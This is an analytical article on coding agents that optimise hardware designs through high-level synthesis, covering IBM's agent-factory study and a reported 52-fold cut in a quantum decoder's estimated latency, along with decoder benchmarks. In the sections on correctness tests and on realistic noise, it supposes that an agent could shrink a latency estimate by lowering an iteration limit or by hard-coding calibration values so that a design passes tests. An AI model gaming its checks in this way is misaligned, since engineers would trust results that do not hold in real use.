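Automatic tools for choosing pragmas are older than coding agents. *Automatic Hardware Pragma Insertion in High-Level Synthesis* (2024), for example, presents a mathematical model that calculates a lower bound on a design's latency, so the search can skip designs that would be too slow. Such tools choose from a fixed set of options. A coding agent can also rewrite the program, for instance by replacing a loop with a formula that gives the same result.

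IBM's researchers call their method an agent factory. A coordinator agent first splits the program into its functions and works out which function calls which. It then assigns one agent to each function, and that agent prepares seven versions of the function.

| Versions | What the agent tries |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original code, unchanged |
| 2 | A few pragmas, to keep the circuit small |
| 3 and 4 | Pipelining, with an initiation interval of 1, 2 or 4 |
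| 5 and 6 | Pipelining with partial or full unrolling |
| 7 | Other changes, such as memory partitioning, merging a function into the code that calls it, or replacing a calculation with a formula |

The system tests whether each version behaves like the original and discards those that fail. The HLS tool then estimates the latency and area of the rest, where area is how much of the chip's resources a design uses.

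The fastest versions of all the functions may not fit on the chip together. The coordinator therefore looks for the combination with the lowest total latency that stays within an area limit. It writes this as an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Here the unknown *x*<sub>k,m</sub> is 1 if the design uses version *m* of function *k*, and 0 if it does not. The solver minimises the total latency under two conditions:

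- (sum of *x*<sub>k,m</sub> over all versions *m*) = 1 for every function *k*, so that the design uses exactly one version of each;
- (sum of *A*<sub>k,m</sub> × *x*<sub>k,m</sub> over all functions and versions) ≤ the area limit, where *A*<sub>k,m</sub> is the area of that version.

The coordinator also has to work out how the latencies combine. Latencies add up when functions run one after another, but only the slowest function counts when they run at the same time. A function inside a loop counts once for every pass. For the encryption standard AES, the coordinator's formula counts one function 11 times, two others 10 times each, a fourth 9 times and the remaining two once each.

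The choice is not obvious. For example, suppose a program calls function A ten times and then function B once, and the area limit is 100 units. The slow version of A takes 50 cycles and 20 units of area, and the fast one takes 20 cycles and 60 units. The slow version of B takes 300 cycles and 20 units, and the fast one takes 100 cycles and 60 units.

| Version of A | Version of B | Total cycles | Area |
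|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 800 | 40 |
| Fast | Slow | 500 | 80 |
| Slow | Fast | 600 | 80 |
| Fast | Fast | 300 | 120 |

The design does not have room for the fast versions of both A and B. Speeding up A saves only 30 cycles per call, compared with 200 for B, but the program calls A ten times, so the best design uses the fast A and the slow B.

The integer linear program saves computing time because it requires estimates for only 42 individual versions, seven for each of the six AES functions. Those versions can be combined in 7<sup>6</sup>, or 117,649, ways. Running every combination through the HLS tool would take more than 80 days at one minute each.

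However, these estimates treat each function in isolation, so they don't account for functions that share data in memory or overlap in a pipeline. The solver therefore returns a ranked list of the best combinations instead of only the top one.

### Stage 2: optimising the program as a whole

The coordinator then assigns a new agent to each combination on the list. Eight agents, for example, explore the top eight combinations in parallel. Each agent has access to the whole program and can change several functions together. It can try new sets of pragmas, merge or reorder loops, reorganise memory that several functions use, or simplify arithmetic that spans more than one function.

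After each change, the agent checks that the program still works and runs the HLS tool to get the new latency and area. When all the agents have finished, the factory selects the fastest valid design they found within the area limit.

The correctness checks in both stages are tests, so they can miss errors that affect only rare inputs. An agent that rewrites code can introduce such errors. An agent that only chooses pragmas is less likely to do so, because the program's calculation stays the same.

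### The test programs and their baselines

The agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, using the models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Six of the twelve programs came from the HLS-Eval benchmark. AES, DES and PRESENT encrypt data, SHA256 computes a digital fingerprint of a file or message, KMP searches for a string in a text, and NW aligns genetic sequences.

The other six came from Rodinia-HLS, a set based on scientific and data-processing tasks. Lavamd simulates particles, hotspot calculates a chip's temperature, and cfd models fluid flow. Leukocyte tracks white blood cells in video, and kmeans and streamcluster sort data points into groups. The researchers fixed the clock cycle at 10 nanoseconds (35 for streamcluster) and averaged the results over five runs. Where the HLS tool gave a range of latencies, they used the midpoint.

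For the HLS-Eval programs, the baseline came from an automatic search. Each loop could have no pragma, pipelining with an interval of 1 or 2, or unrolling by a factor of 2 or 4. Five options per loop give 5<sup>n</sup> combinations for *n* loops, so the researchers limited the number of versions per function. They then used an integer linear program to choose the best set.

This baseline is a fairer comparison than naive code, but the search that produced it could not partition memory or combine pipelining with unrolling in the same loop. In the 1,000-step example, it would have chosen pipelining alone, which takes 1,009 cycles. An agent that added unrolling and partitioning, both textbook methods, would have beaten this baseline 7.5-fold.

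The restriction probably mattered, because Bhandwaldar and colleagues found that memory partitioning had the greatest effect of any pragma and produced the largest gains on AES, DES and PRESENT. They deliberately left it out of the baseline to see what agents could add to a simple choice of loop pragmas, so their results do not show how the agents compare with an automatic search that can also partition memory.

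For the Rodinia programs, the researchers compared the agents' designs with reference versions that already included optimisations such as pipelining. They are less clear about which version they measured the speed-ups against. Their method defines baseline latency as the latency of the unoptimised design. On leukocyte, the highest speed-up, about 14- to 15-fold, came from "a baseline optimization" that the agents did not reproduce. Because a baseline achieved this speed-up, at least this figure must be measured against a slower version.

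### Results with one to ten agents

The mean speed-up rose with the number of agents in stage 2, up to eight, and then fell slightly. The table's value for one agent is calculated from the 5.9% improvement the researchers report between one agent and two.

| Agents in stage 2 | Mean speed-up over baseline |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 4.1 |
| 2 | 4.31 |
| 4 | 4.92 |
| 8 | 7.07 |
| 10 | 6.53 |

The paper's abstract gives a 7.07-fold speed-up as the result of scaling from one to ten agents, but that figure is for eight agents. A single agent in stage 2 achieved about a fourfold speed-up, and eight agents improved on that by a factor of 1.7. In some cases, eight agents did better than ten. The researchers attribute this to chance in the agents' exploration and, for programs near their area limit, to a lack of room for improvement.

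Results varied widely between programs. KMP reached a speed-up of about 10 to 12 times with few agents, then levelled off. Cfd, hotspot and kmeans improved more gradually, to between 7 and 10 times. Lavamd reached about 8 times, with a better balance of speed and area than the reference versions. On leukocyte, the agents' own designs were about 7 to 10 times faster than the starting point. SHA256 gained almost nothing from stage 1. AES did about as well with eight agents as with ten.

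The figures for streamcluster are doubtful. The body of the paper describes a rise from about 6-fold to over 20-fold, the largest gain, but the abstract names leukocyte and kmeans, at about 10-fold, as examples of the strongest results. The introduction also gives a mean speed-up of 8.27 instead of 7.07. If streamcluster's speed-up were about 5.6 instead of 20 and the other eleven stayed the same, an arithmetic mean of 8.27 would fall to 7.07. The higher figures may therefore come from an earlier version of the results.

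The agents mostly rediscovered established practice. They partitioned memory, and they found that pipelining often helps little, or even does harm, unless the programmer first deals with memory bottlenecks and steps that depend on earlier ones. They only occasionally rewrote the code itself. The models may well have learned these techniques from text about hardware design, since "no hardware-specific training" means only that nobody trained them specially for the task.

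The winning design often came from a combination that the solver had not ranked first. Bhandwaldar and colleagues conclude that optimising the whole program reveals improvements that are missed when each function is optimised separately. This is plausible, given what the solver's estimates leave out, but chance could produce the same pattern, because if eight starting points were equally good, the top-ranked one would win only one time in eight.

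These explanations are hard to separate in this experiment because each additional agent adds both a new starting point and more computing effort. Comparing eight agents that all start from the top-ranked combination with eight that start from different combinations would help show which matters.

The median run used 5.8 million tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write. Runs ranged from 1.1 million to 45 million tokens, so it is hard to predict how many a single run will use.

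### From FPGA estimates to custom chips

The researchers also examined whether the results would carry over to custom chips. They ran the six HLS-Eval designs through ABC, an open-source tool that translates a circuit into logic gates, and compared ABC's area estimates with the HLS tool's. The correlation was 0.99 for SHA256, but only 0.60 for DES and 0.28 for PRESENT. Bhandwaldar and colleagues explain that HLS tools estimate area less accurately for designs with more memory. This could be a weakness in any method that uses the estimates to enforce an area limit.

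They estimated latency by multiplying the HLS tool's cycle count by ABC's estimate of the clock period. By this estimate, the designs were between 1.4 and 14.5 times faster than the baseline. Including the clock period accounts for any slowdown in the clock, which a cycle count alone would miss, but neither number was measured on a running chip.

The gains on these six programs typically levelled off after four agents. The overall mean still rose by 44% between four and eight agents, so much of that rise probably came from the larger Rodinia programs.

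Bhandwaldar and colleagues describe the study as preliminary. Its twelve small programs, several of them well studied, cannot represent the full range of hardware design. All the agents used one family of models and one HLS tool, with an FPGA as the main target. The researchers did not compare their method with AutoDSE, an established system that searches for good pragmas automatically, so it is unclear how much better the agents are than the best conventional tools.

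### Why agents might work with HLS instead of RTL

Coding agents can also write RTL directly, which gives them control over every clock cycle. But in *From Pragmas to Partners*, a position paper published a month before IBM's study, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that HLS is a better level of abstraction for much of the work.

Their main argument is that HLS makes trial and error more efficient. An agent may need many attempts to find a good design, and with HLS it can first run each version as ordinary software, which is much faster than simulating RTL. RTL code and simulation logs are also longer, so the agent has to process more tokens on each attempt.

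HLS also makes it easier to change a circuit without changing what it calculates. To pipeline a loop, an agent adds one line to the program, and the tool works out the new timing. The same change in RTL may require extensive rewriting, with more chances for error. The agent can test each new version against the original program. Engineers can also reuse the program for a different FPGA, or to save power instead of time, by changing the pragmas and the tool's settings.

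The argument about a reference program is weaker than the others, because an agent that writes RTL can use one too. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same reference programs for both approaches. They found that the HLS designs were 2.31 times faster on average, although direct RTL did better on two small tasks.

Zhang and colleagues foresee agents that move between HLS and RTL, and do not expect HLS to replace RTL. They acknowledge several weaknesses in current HLS tools. The tools' reports are hard to relate to particular lines of code, and they often give no useful latency figure when the amount of work depends on the data. Engineers must also search for errors at several levels, with little help in tracing a fault in the RTL back to the program.

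HLS tools also support only a limited range of connections to other hardware, so engineers often have to write additional circuits by hand to link an HLS design to the system around it. A decoder would need such links to receive syndromes from the quantum computer's control system and return its answers. Zhang and colleagues think agents could write these circuits, but IBM's study did not test this.

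Zhang and colleagues also propose a scale of autonomy for HLS agents, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. At level 0, people do all the optimisation. A level 2 agent searches a fixed set of options on its own, and a level 3 agent carries out longer tasks under strong safeguards, including checks that two designs are logically equivalent. A level 5 system would design hardware from start to finish and improve the HLS tools themselves. In early 2026, they placed most existing systems at levels 1 and 2. IBM's agent factory goes beyond level 2 in that its agents can rewrite the program freely, but it relies on tests, which give weaker guarantees of correctness than level 3 requires.

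## October 2026: the 52-fold cut in estimated latency for $26

On 18 October 2026, Ivezic reported that chip-design agents at IBM had cut a quantum decoder's estimated latency 52-fold for $26. The article's two-sentence summary gives the ratio but not the two latencies or the decoder's name. The decoder may well be Relay-BP, since IBM calls it the fastest and most accurate decoder for qLDPC codes.

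Five days earlier, IBM Research had published a news post by Peter Hess, *Making AI-driven chip design affordable with open agent factories and distributed inference at scale*. The post and Ivezic's article seem to concern the same work, given the post's date, its emphasis on cost and its use of "agent factories", a term IBM's researchers had used for their system in March. The October agents may therefore be a later version of the March system. This is unconfirmed, and the post's title does not mention a decoder. IBM Research also lists the post under topics such as AI hardware and logic scaling, not quantum computing.

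### What the agents' design may have been compared with

The ratio alone does not show how fast the new design is, because a drop from 52 milliseconds to 1 millisecond would be 52-fold, and so would a drop from 52 microseconds to 1 microsecond. The design the agents started from is also unknown.

The agents' starting design was probably much slower than IBM's 2025 FPGA decoder, perhaps a program that nobody had yet adapted for hardware. A 52-fold cut from that decoder's average of 480 nanoseconds would leave about 9 nanoseconds. The decoder needs roughly 20 iterations on average, one after another, so each would have to take less than half a nanosecond. A clock cycle lasts 2 nanoseconds even in a fast FPGA design, and a custom chip would have to run at more than 2 billion cycles per second and complete a whole iteration in every cycle.

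Other researchers start their agents from such programs. Ding and colleagues, for example, supplied a correct but unoptimised C++ program for each task. The choice of baseline made a large difference in *SparseCraft* (2026), where an agent designed an accelerator for calculations in which most of the numbers are zero. On a score combining energy, delay and area, the agent's best design beat the standard configuration by a factor of 164 but the best expert configuration by a factor of only 2.14.

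The 52-fold gain is well above any that Bhandwaldar and colleagues reported in March for their twelve programs. The agents may have improved, the baseline may have been weaker, or the decoder may have had more work that a circuit can do in parallel. Comparing the design's speed and area with those of an expert's circuit for the same decoder on the same chip would help tell these explanations apart.

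### Why the correctness test matters

A decoder's estimated latency can fall without any improvement in the circuit, because a worst-case estimate for belief propagation depends on the maximum number of iterations. For example, lowering Relay-BP-1's limit from 18,080 iterations to 348 would cut its worst-case estimate 52-fold.

The decoder would still give the same answer for most syndromes but fail more often on the difficult ones. There is no evidence that IBM's agents took this shortcut, but a test on a few thousand typical syndromes could easily miss it.

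Ding and colleagues showed their agents only one test input and judged the designs with hidden tests, which makes it harder for an agent to tailor a design to the tests. *SparseCraft* requires a design's output to match the expected result bit for bit.

A decoder doesn't need an exact match, as the low-precision numbers in IBM's 2025 chip showed. Checking that the logical error rate stays the same is a better test, but it takes many trials. Relay-BP failed about 7 times per million in one of Müller and colleagues' experiments, so observing 100 failures at that rate would take about 14 million simulated syndromes. If the agents' design is an HLS program, engineers can run it as ordinary software, which makes a test of this size more practical.

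### What the $26 may cover

The $26 is probably the cost of running the language model. It would pay for well under an hour of a chip engineer's time, so it almost certainly excludes the work of the people who wrote the original program, set up the agents and checked the results.

Similar studies report model costs of the same order. *SparseCraft* reports $8.12 and $6.70 per run for its two versions of the search. *Beacon* (2026), in which agents design AI accelerators made of several smaller chips, reports about $4.94 per run. These amounts exclude the cost of the computers that evaluate the designs. Evaluation took 74.5% of the running time in *Beacon*, and the model accounted for only 8% to 10% of the active time in *SparseCraft*. If IBM calculated its $26 in the same way, computing time for the design tools and any licence fees would be extra.

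The price is also a poor measure of how much work the agents did. *Beacon*'s run used 35.9 million tokens at about 14 cents per million, and at that rate $26 would buy nearly 190 million. The median run in IBM's March study used 5.8 million tokens, which would cost $26 at about $4.50 per million. So $26 could pay for a run of that length with an expensive model or one about 30 times longer with a cheap model.

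Hess's title may point to the cheaper kind. Distributed inference spreads the work of running a model over several machines, and "open" could refer to either the models or the agents' software. If IBM ran an open model on its own machines, the $26 would be an estimate of computing costs based on the hourly price IBM assumed for the hardware.

The $26 may cover every attempt or only the successful one. In March, a tenth of the runs used more than 13.4 million tokens, over twice the median, and results varied from run to run. If IBM ran the October experiment ten times at $26 each and reported the best design, finding that design cost $260. Even $260 is much less than an engineer earns in a week, so the low cost is easier to believe than the size of the speed-up.

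## How far the agents' designs are from real-time operation

Ivezic set out to check "how far the designs are from real time", wording that implies they still fall short. The gap depends on the latency of the agents' best design and the deadline it must meet. The 52-fold figure gives neither, but it means that the best design's estimated latency is 1/52 of the starting design's. The cut is therefore enough to meet a given deadline only if the starting design's estimated latency was at most 52 times that deadline.

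### The starting latency that each deadline requires

If the starting design took *L* microseconds, the agents' design takes *L*/52. It meets a deadline of *D* microseconds only if *L* is at most 52 × *D*.

| Deadline | Time allowed | Slowest starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Average of IBM's 2025 FPGA decoder | 0.48 microseconds | 25 microseconds |
| One round on a superconducting machine | 1 microsecond | 52 microseconds |
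| Eight rounds | 8 microseconds | 416 microseconds |
| Reaction time that resource estimates often assume | 10 microseconds | 520 microseconds |
| Twelve rounds | 12 microseconds | 624 microseconds |
| Budget that Kell and colleagues assume for atoms and ions | 1 millisecond | 52 milliseconds |

The 1-microsecond deadline applies to a decoder that processes one round at a time. IBM's Relay-BP decoder processes rounds in windows of 12, so it has 12 microseconds per window, or 8 if successive windows overlap by four rounds. A 52-fold cut would reduce a starting latency of 400 microseconds to 7.7, just under the 8-microsecond limit.

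Those limits apply to throughput, while the 10-microsecond reaction time is a limit on latency. It must also cover readout and data transfer, so only part of it is available for decoding.

Engineers can relax the throughput limit by running several copies of a decoder, but only if the copies don't have to wait for each other. Jin and colleagues distinguish sliding windows, which must run in order because each passes its result to the next, from parallel windows, which have extra rounds on both sides as a buffer so that each copy can decode its window independently. With three copies and a new window every 8 microseconds, each copy could take 24 microseconds, but the answer would then arrive 24 microseconds after the window closed, too late for a 10-microsecond reaction time.

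For the same reason, a time per round can be misleading. *Closing the loop on memory* (2026), which presents TEMPO-BP, a competitor to Relay-BP, warns that dividing a window's decoding time by its number of rounds gives an average time per round, not a latency. IBM's 40 nanoseconds per round is such an average, and a machine waiting at a T gate gets no result until the decoder has finished the whole window. *Quantum Compiler Design for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing* (2026), a survey, nevertheless lists a "sub-microsecond per-round latency" for another FPGA decoder.

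Whether a 52-fold cut is enough depends on the starting latency, as two hypothetical programs for one half of the Gross code show. The first handles one check per clock cycle, as the circuit of Kell and colleagues does. With the 10-nanosecond clock of IBM's March study, one iteration over 936 checks takes 9.4 microseconds, and 20 iterations take 187 microseconds. A 52-fold cut would reduce that to 3.6 microseconds, fast enough for an eight-round window.

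The second program is naive code that computes one message at a time, taking ten cycles for each. If each of the 9,000 possible errors takes part in three checks, an iteration involves 27,000 messages and takes 2.7 milliseconds. Twenty iterations take 54 milliseconds, which a 52-fold cut reduces to about 1 millisecond. That is 130 times too slow for an eight-round window and slightly too slow even for the atom and ion budget. This outcome is quite possible, since the agents probably started from a program that nobody had adapted for hardware.

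### Placement, routing and clock speed

An HLS tool estimates a circuit's latency before the circuit is laid out on a chip. After the tool produces the RTL, other software converts it into the chip's logic units, assigns each unit a location (placement) and chooses the wires that connect them (routing). Only then can the software calculate how long the slowest signal takes to travel from one storage element to the next. This delay sets the shortest possible clock cycle, and the latency is the number of cycles multiplied by the cycle length.

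Larger circuits usually have slower clocks because their signals travel farther through more congested wiring. Jin and colleagues placed and routed versions of Rapids for surface codes of different distances on the same type of FPGA.

| Distance | Share of the chip's logic units | Clock (million cycles per second) | Microseconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 606 | 0.17 |
| 11 | 9.6% | 556 | 0.26 |
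| 15 | 25.4% | 513 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 49.7% | 424 | 0.94 |

The distance-19 decoder needs 400 cycles per round. Using the smallest version's clock speed would give an estimate of 0.66 microseconds per round, which is 30% too low. The two-chip version handles twice as much per cycle as the single-chip version, but its clock is 4% slower, so the time per round fell by a factor of 1.93 rather than 2.

Part of a circuit can slow the clock even if it does not contain the slowest signal. In Kell and colleagues' decoder, a separate unit checks whether the proposed errors reproduce the syndrome, so that decoding can stop early. The unit runs alongside the main calculation, but its wires crowd the chip and lower the maximum clock speed. The designers suggest that a later version could reuse the main circuit for this check, which would save space but lose some speed.

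IBM's own Relay-BP decoder, an extreme case, completes an iteration in two cycles, but its dense wiring limits the clock to about 83 million cycles per second. If the October agents cut the number of cycles by unrolling loops, as the March agents often did, the latency estimate is most doubtful for the designs with the largest gains.

At least one research group has taken a decoder from an HLS program to a working chip. *Zero-G* (2026) describes a decoder written in C++, which the researchers turned into an FPGA circuit with AMD's Vitis tool and ran on a Versal V80 accelerator card. They placed it inside Coyote, a ready-made circuit that connects it to the host computer and memory, and it runs at Coyote's clock speed of 250 million cycles per second. At that speed, a design whose latency estimate assumed 500 million cycles per second would take twice as long as estimated, even if it could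 run faster on its own.

### Fitting the decoder on the chip

A design that stays within its area limit in the HLS tool's estimate can still fail to fit on the chip. *CHEQ* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts as many copies of a decoder as possible on one FPGA and tests them all at once. The team used Helios, an open-source union-find decoder for the surface code, unrelated to Quantinuum's computer of the same name.

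At distance 7, a Helios decoder takes about 41,000 logic units, and 20 copies fit on the chip. At distance 13, it takes 368,000, and only two fit. At the two smaller distances, the copies and the test equipment used 78% to 85% of the logic units, but they occupied 94% to 99% of the blocks into which an FPGA groups those units. The placement software could not pack the logic any more tightly to make room for more copies.

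If a decoder is too large for one chip, splitting it between two slows belief propagation more than it slows Rapids. Rapids passes data forward through a fixed sequence of stages, so engineers can put some stages on a second chip and add the delay of the link only once. Belief propagation sends messages in both directions in every iteration, so each iteration would have to wait for a round trip between the chips, which Jin and colleagues put at about 0.5 microseconds. The 20 iterations that IBM's decoder needs on average would then take at least 10 microseconds instead of 0.48.

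Jin and colleagues conclude that IBM's design, which handles only half of the decoding problem and already fills half a chip, has no clear path to joint decoding or larger codes. This may be true of the fully parallel layout, but not of belief propagation in general. The more compact joint decoder in *A Scalable FPGA Architecture* reuses its hardware within an iteration, so three copies fit on one FPGA. Coding agents could help choose between such layouts, provided that someone checks the results after routing.

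Higher accuracy can also require several times the hardware. A single copy of the decoder by Kell and colleagues matches the accuracy of BP+OSD. To match Relay-BP, they combine the results of three copies, each of which processes the checks in a different random order and needs its own FPGA.

### Getting data in and out

Designers often time the decoding circuit alone. Kell and colleagues measured their 5.1-microsecond average with a timer on the FPGA and no communication with another computer. They also tested a simple interface, a Windows computer with a 1-gigabit Ethernet connection, which had a latency of 34 microseconds. They expect optical or specialised serial links to reduce this to hundreds of nanoseconds.

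With a slow connection, most of a 52-fold gain disappears. Suppose that the agents cut decoding from 52 microseconds to 1.

| Connection | Total before | Total after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 52-fold |
| 0.5 microseconds | 52.5 microseconds | 1.5 microseconds | 35-fold |
| 34 microseconds | 86 microseconds | 35 microseconds | 2.5-fold |

An HLS estimate covers the circuit the program describes, so it includes a connection only if the engineers included it in the design. Suitable equipment is becoming easier to buy. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction's New Supply Chain* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that by September 2026 several vendors supplied the classical part of the correction loop and gave measured latencies for it.

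### Iterations that vary with the syndrome

The latency of a belief-propagation decoder depends on how many iterations it runs. Kell and colleagues' decoder averages 1.6 iterations at a physical error rate of 1 in 10,000, against a limit of 30, which is why its average latency of 5.1 microseconds is far below its worst case of 97.9. An HLS tool could therefore give two latencies for this circuit that differ by a factor of 19, depending on the number of iterations it assumes. Moving from the higher estimate to the lower would be a 19-fold cut, compared with the 52-fold cut reported for the agents, without any change to the circuit.

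The designers considered accuracy as well as speed when they chose the limit of 30. They simulated the logical error rate for different limits and found that raising the limit beyond a certain point hardly improved it.

The average also depends on the noise level. Tang and colleagues cite an estimate of less than 240 nanoseconds for Relay-BP-1 on an FPGA, less than half of IBM's 480. This estimate applies to physical error rates below 0.1%, where the decoder needs fewer than ten iterations on average.

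Decoders can also rank differently by average time and by the time of their slowest cases. *GPU-Based Parallel BP Decoding for Quantum LDPC Memory* (2026) compares decoders for a 144-qubit code on graphics processors, using only syndromes that a first attempt at belief propagation failed to solve. One decoder, BP-SF, guesses which unstable parts of the syndrome are causing the failure and tries several modified versions. Only one case in a thousand takes longer than the 99.9th percentile time in the table.

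| Decoder | Average | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| BP-SF, all attempts at once | 1.1 milliseconds | 7.0 milliseconds |
| BP-SF, eight attempts at a time | 1.6 milliseconds | 27.1 milliseconds |
| BP+OSD | about 9 milliseconds | 11.3 milliseconds |
| Relay-BP, eight chains | 6.8 milliseconds | 92.6 milliseconds |

BP-SF running eight attempts at a time is nearly six times faster than BP+OSD on average, but it takes more than twice as long at the 99.9th percentile. OSD does much the same work for every syndrome, so its times vary little. An agent that compared only averages could therefore pick the wrong design, although these figures exclude the easy syndromes and don't measure Relay-BP's speed on an FPGA.

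### How often a decoder misses a 1-microsecond deadline

Park and colleagues ran 10 billion trials for each setting to find rare late answers. Sending that many simulated syndromes from another computer would be slow, so their FPGA generates the errors next to the decoders.

At distance 13, the noise model contains 41,909 possible errors, but only about 16 of them occur in a trial. Testing every error in every trial would waste nearly all the work. For an error with probability *p*, the generator instead draws the number of trials to skip before its next occurrence:

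gap = ln(*U*)/ln(1 − *p*), rounded down,

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *p* is 0.1%, the average gap is about 1,000 trials, and the generator jumps straight across it. It works through trials in batches of, for example, 4,096. Each batch needs one draw per occurrence and one more per possible error to reach the end of the batch. That makes 41,909/4,096 + 16, or about 26 draws per trial. The generator makes one draw per clock cycle and the decoder needs about 67 cycles per trial, so a single generator can supply two decoders.

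In each trial, the decoder received a number of rounds equal to the code's distance. Park and colleagues measured the time from the arrival of the last round until the decoder finished its answer, and compared the answer with the errors the generator had created.

| Distance | Physical error rate | Answers later than 1 microsecond | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1% | about 4,400 | 535,171 |
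| 13 | 0.1% | about 302,000 | 1,311 |
| 7 | 0.05% | about 140 | 34,058 |
| 13 | 0.05% | about 10,200 | 3 |

(All counts are out of 10 billion trials.)

A larger code makes wrong answers rarer but late ones more common, because the decoder has more data to process in the same time. At an error rate of 0.1%, increasing the code distance from 7 to 13 reduced wrong answers 408-fold and increased late ones 69-fold. For this decoder, late answers outnumber wrong ones at distance 11 and above.

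The harm from a late answer depends on whether the machine can wait for it. Starling, an error-corrected computer that IBM plans for 2029, is meant to run 100 million operations on about 200 logical qubits, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* (2026). If every operation needed one decoding and answers were late as often as in the worst setting here, about 3,000 answers would miss the deadline. Nearly all of them would arrive within another microsecond, so waiting for them would add about 3 milliseconds to the whole computation. If the control system went ahead without them, each late answer could introduce an error.

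Only 13 of the 10 billion answers at distance 13 took longer than 2 microseconds. The test ran at 100 million cycles per second, so 2 microseconds is 200 cycles. If the same circuit could run twice as fast, 200 cycles would take 1 microsecond, and the number of late answers would fall from 302,000 to 13. A moderate error in an estimated clock speed can therefore change the number of missed deadlines by several orders of magnitude.

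Such a test is practical even for rare events. Ten billion trials took 3.4 minutes at distance 7 and 56 minutes at distance 13. To test another decoder, engineers have to adapt the two parts of the system that handle the decoder's inputs and outputs. They could test an HLS design by IBM's agents the same way once they had routed it and loaded it onto an FPGA, although a decoder for the Gross code would also need that code's noise model.

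### Accuracy under realistic noise

The tests described so far use simplified noise. Park and colleagues left out the errors that occur while qubits are idle. Kell and colleagues tested their FPGA version on a single round, also without idle errors. Jin and colleagues used a model of superconducting hardware for the surface code but gave every operation the same error rate for the Gross code. These choices are reasonable for comparing decoders, but qubits in a real processor differ in quality, and their error rates drift.

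A decoder has to adjust to these changes, because belief propagation starts from the probability of each error. The circuit of Kell and colleagues loads these starting values into memory blocks before it begins, so an operator can replace them after a new calibration. Rapids instead builds the fixed numbers for much of its neural network into the wiring, which uses a fifth of the logic units that general multipliers would need. An agent could similarly make a belief-propagation circuit smaller and faster by turning the starting values into constants. The design would pass every test that used those values, but engineers would have to rebuild the circuit whenever the calibration changed.

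Real hardware also provides information that simple simulations leave out. Readouts produce analogue signals, some clearer than others. In an experiment with a distance-3 code on superconducting qubits, cited by Tang and colleagues, taking this clarity into account lowered a matching decoder's logical error rate by up to 6.8%. Using this information would require a data path wider than one bit per measurement, and so a different circuit.

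A slower decoder is sometimes the better choice because it is more accurate. For the Gross code at a physical error rate of 0.1%, the most accurate version of Rapids makes 16 times fewer logical errors than IBM's real-time version of Relay-BP. It needs two FPGAs and has a latency of 8.0 microseconds, about 17 times IBM's average decoding time. That is still below the 10-microsecond reaction time and leaves 2 microseconds for readout and data transfer. A smaller version has a latency of 6.2 microseconds and needs a fifth of the hardware, but it makes about a hundred times as many errors.

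### Decoders in late 2026

The agents' design is still at the estimate stage, which comes before bench tests and live operation. In a bench test, the decoder runs on real hardware but receives simulated syndromes, while in live operation the syndromes come from a running quantum computer.

| Stage | Decoder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design-tool estimate | IBM agents' design | 52 times faster than its starting point |
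| Routed design, simulated noise | Rapids for the Gross code | 8.0 microseconds |
| Bench test | IBM's Relay-BP on an FPGA | 0.48 microseconds on average |
| Bench test | Kell and colleagues' FPGA decoder | 5.1 microseconds on average, 97.9 at worst |
| Bench test | Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX | 5.81 microseconds at worst in one test |
| Bench test | IonQ's decoder on a laptop processor | Kept up with 408 simulated logical qubits |
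| Live | Google's Willow | About 63 microseconds |
| Live | Quantinuum's Helios | Fast enough to guide a computation |

Nvidia tested decoders on Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 processors designed to run neural networks. The system's software assigns every calculation to a clock cycle in advance, and the data stay in memory on the chips, so running times are predictable. According to a Russian news report, *Nvidia заявила, что Groq 3 LPX ускоряет декодирование ошибок квантовых компьютеров* (2026), Nvidia ran a modified Relay-BP that decodes bit flips and phase errors together. Decoding one window of a 144-qubit code took 5.81 microseconds in the worst case, under simulated superconducting noise. Latency was more than 100 times lower than for Relay-BP on a graphics processor, and there were about half as many logical errors.

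Nvidia also reported that one iteration was 14 times faster than on an FPGA. The comparison was probably with a slower FPGA design than IBM's, whose iterations take 24 nanoseconds. Being 14 times faster than IBM's circuit would mean finishing an iteration in 1.7 nanoseconds, which is too little time to exchange messages across a set of processors.

The most demanding live result came from Quantinuum (2026), which announced on 2 December that a graphics processor had decoded errors during a computation on Helios and returned its answers in time to guide the next operations. The computation combined two codes, one of which, Bring's code, stores eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones. At seven points, the next step depended on a measurement, which gives 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, possible paths. Unlike in a memory experiment, the machine had to use the decoder's answer before it could continue.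 But Helios is a trapped-ion machine, which can allow a decoder a thousand times longer to respond than IBM's hardware does.

IBM, meanwhile, was building places to test decoders next to its quantum computers. IBM (2026) announced on 5 November that it had installed machines, including its 120-qubit Nighthawk processor, alongside Umbra, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory supercomputer with AMD processors and graphics chips. Researchers are to use the platform to study decoding and the software that coordinates it. IT-Online's *AMD builds the classical foundation for quantum's future* (2026) explains that AMD recommends a different product for decoding close to the quantum processor: its Versal chips, which include reconfigurable circuits. It also mentions continuing work by IBM and AMD on decoding with FPGAs, the kind of hardware for which IBM's agents produced designs in March.

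On 16 November, five days after a progress report on Starling, IBM Research published a release on its work with AMD to decode errors at scale. The same day, IBM, Nvidia and Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, announced plans for a similar platform with Nvidia's graphics processors. Nvidia presented a new decoding algorithm at the same time, which it said was up to 13,000 times faster than existing methods, according to *NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab pair GPUs with quantum chips for error fixes* (Rojas, 2026).

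IBM measures its overall progress against a US Department of Energy target of 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations by late 2028. Its experiments have reached 70 logical qubits and 438 hard operations, so the number of operations has to grow about 230-fold.

The decoding hardware for Starling would be large but manageable if IBM's 2025 circuit were sufficient. Storing 200 logical qubits in the Gross code takes 17 blocks that hold 12 each. With one FPGA for each half of the decoding problem, the 17 blocks would need 34 chips, drawing about 2 kilowatts at 58 watts each. The most accurate version of Rapids would need the same number of chips and slightly less power. Both totals cover only stored qubits, and a machine that runs 100 million operations also needs decoders for those operations.
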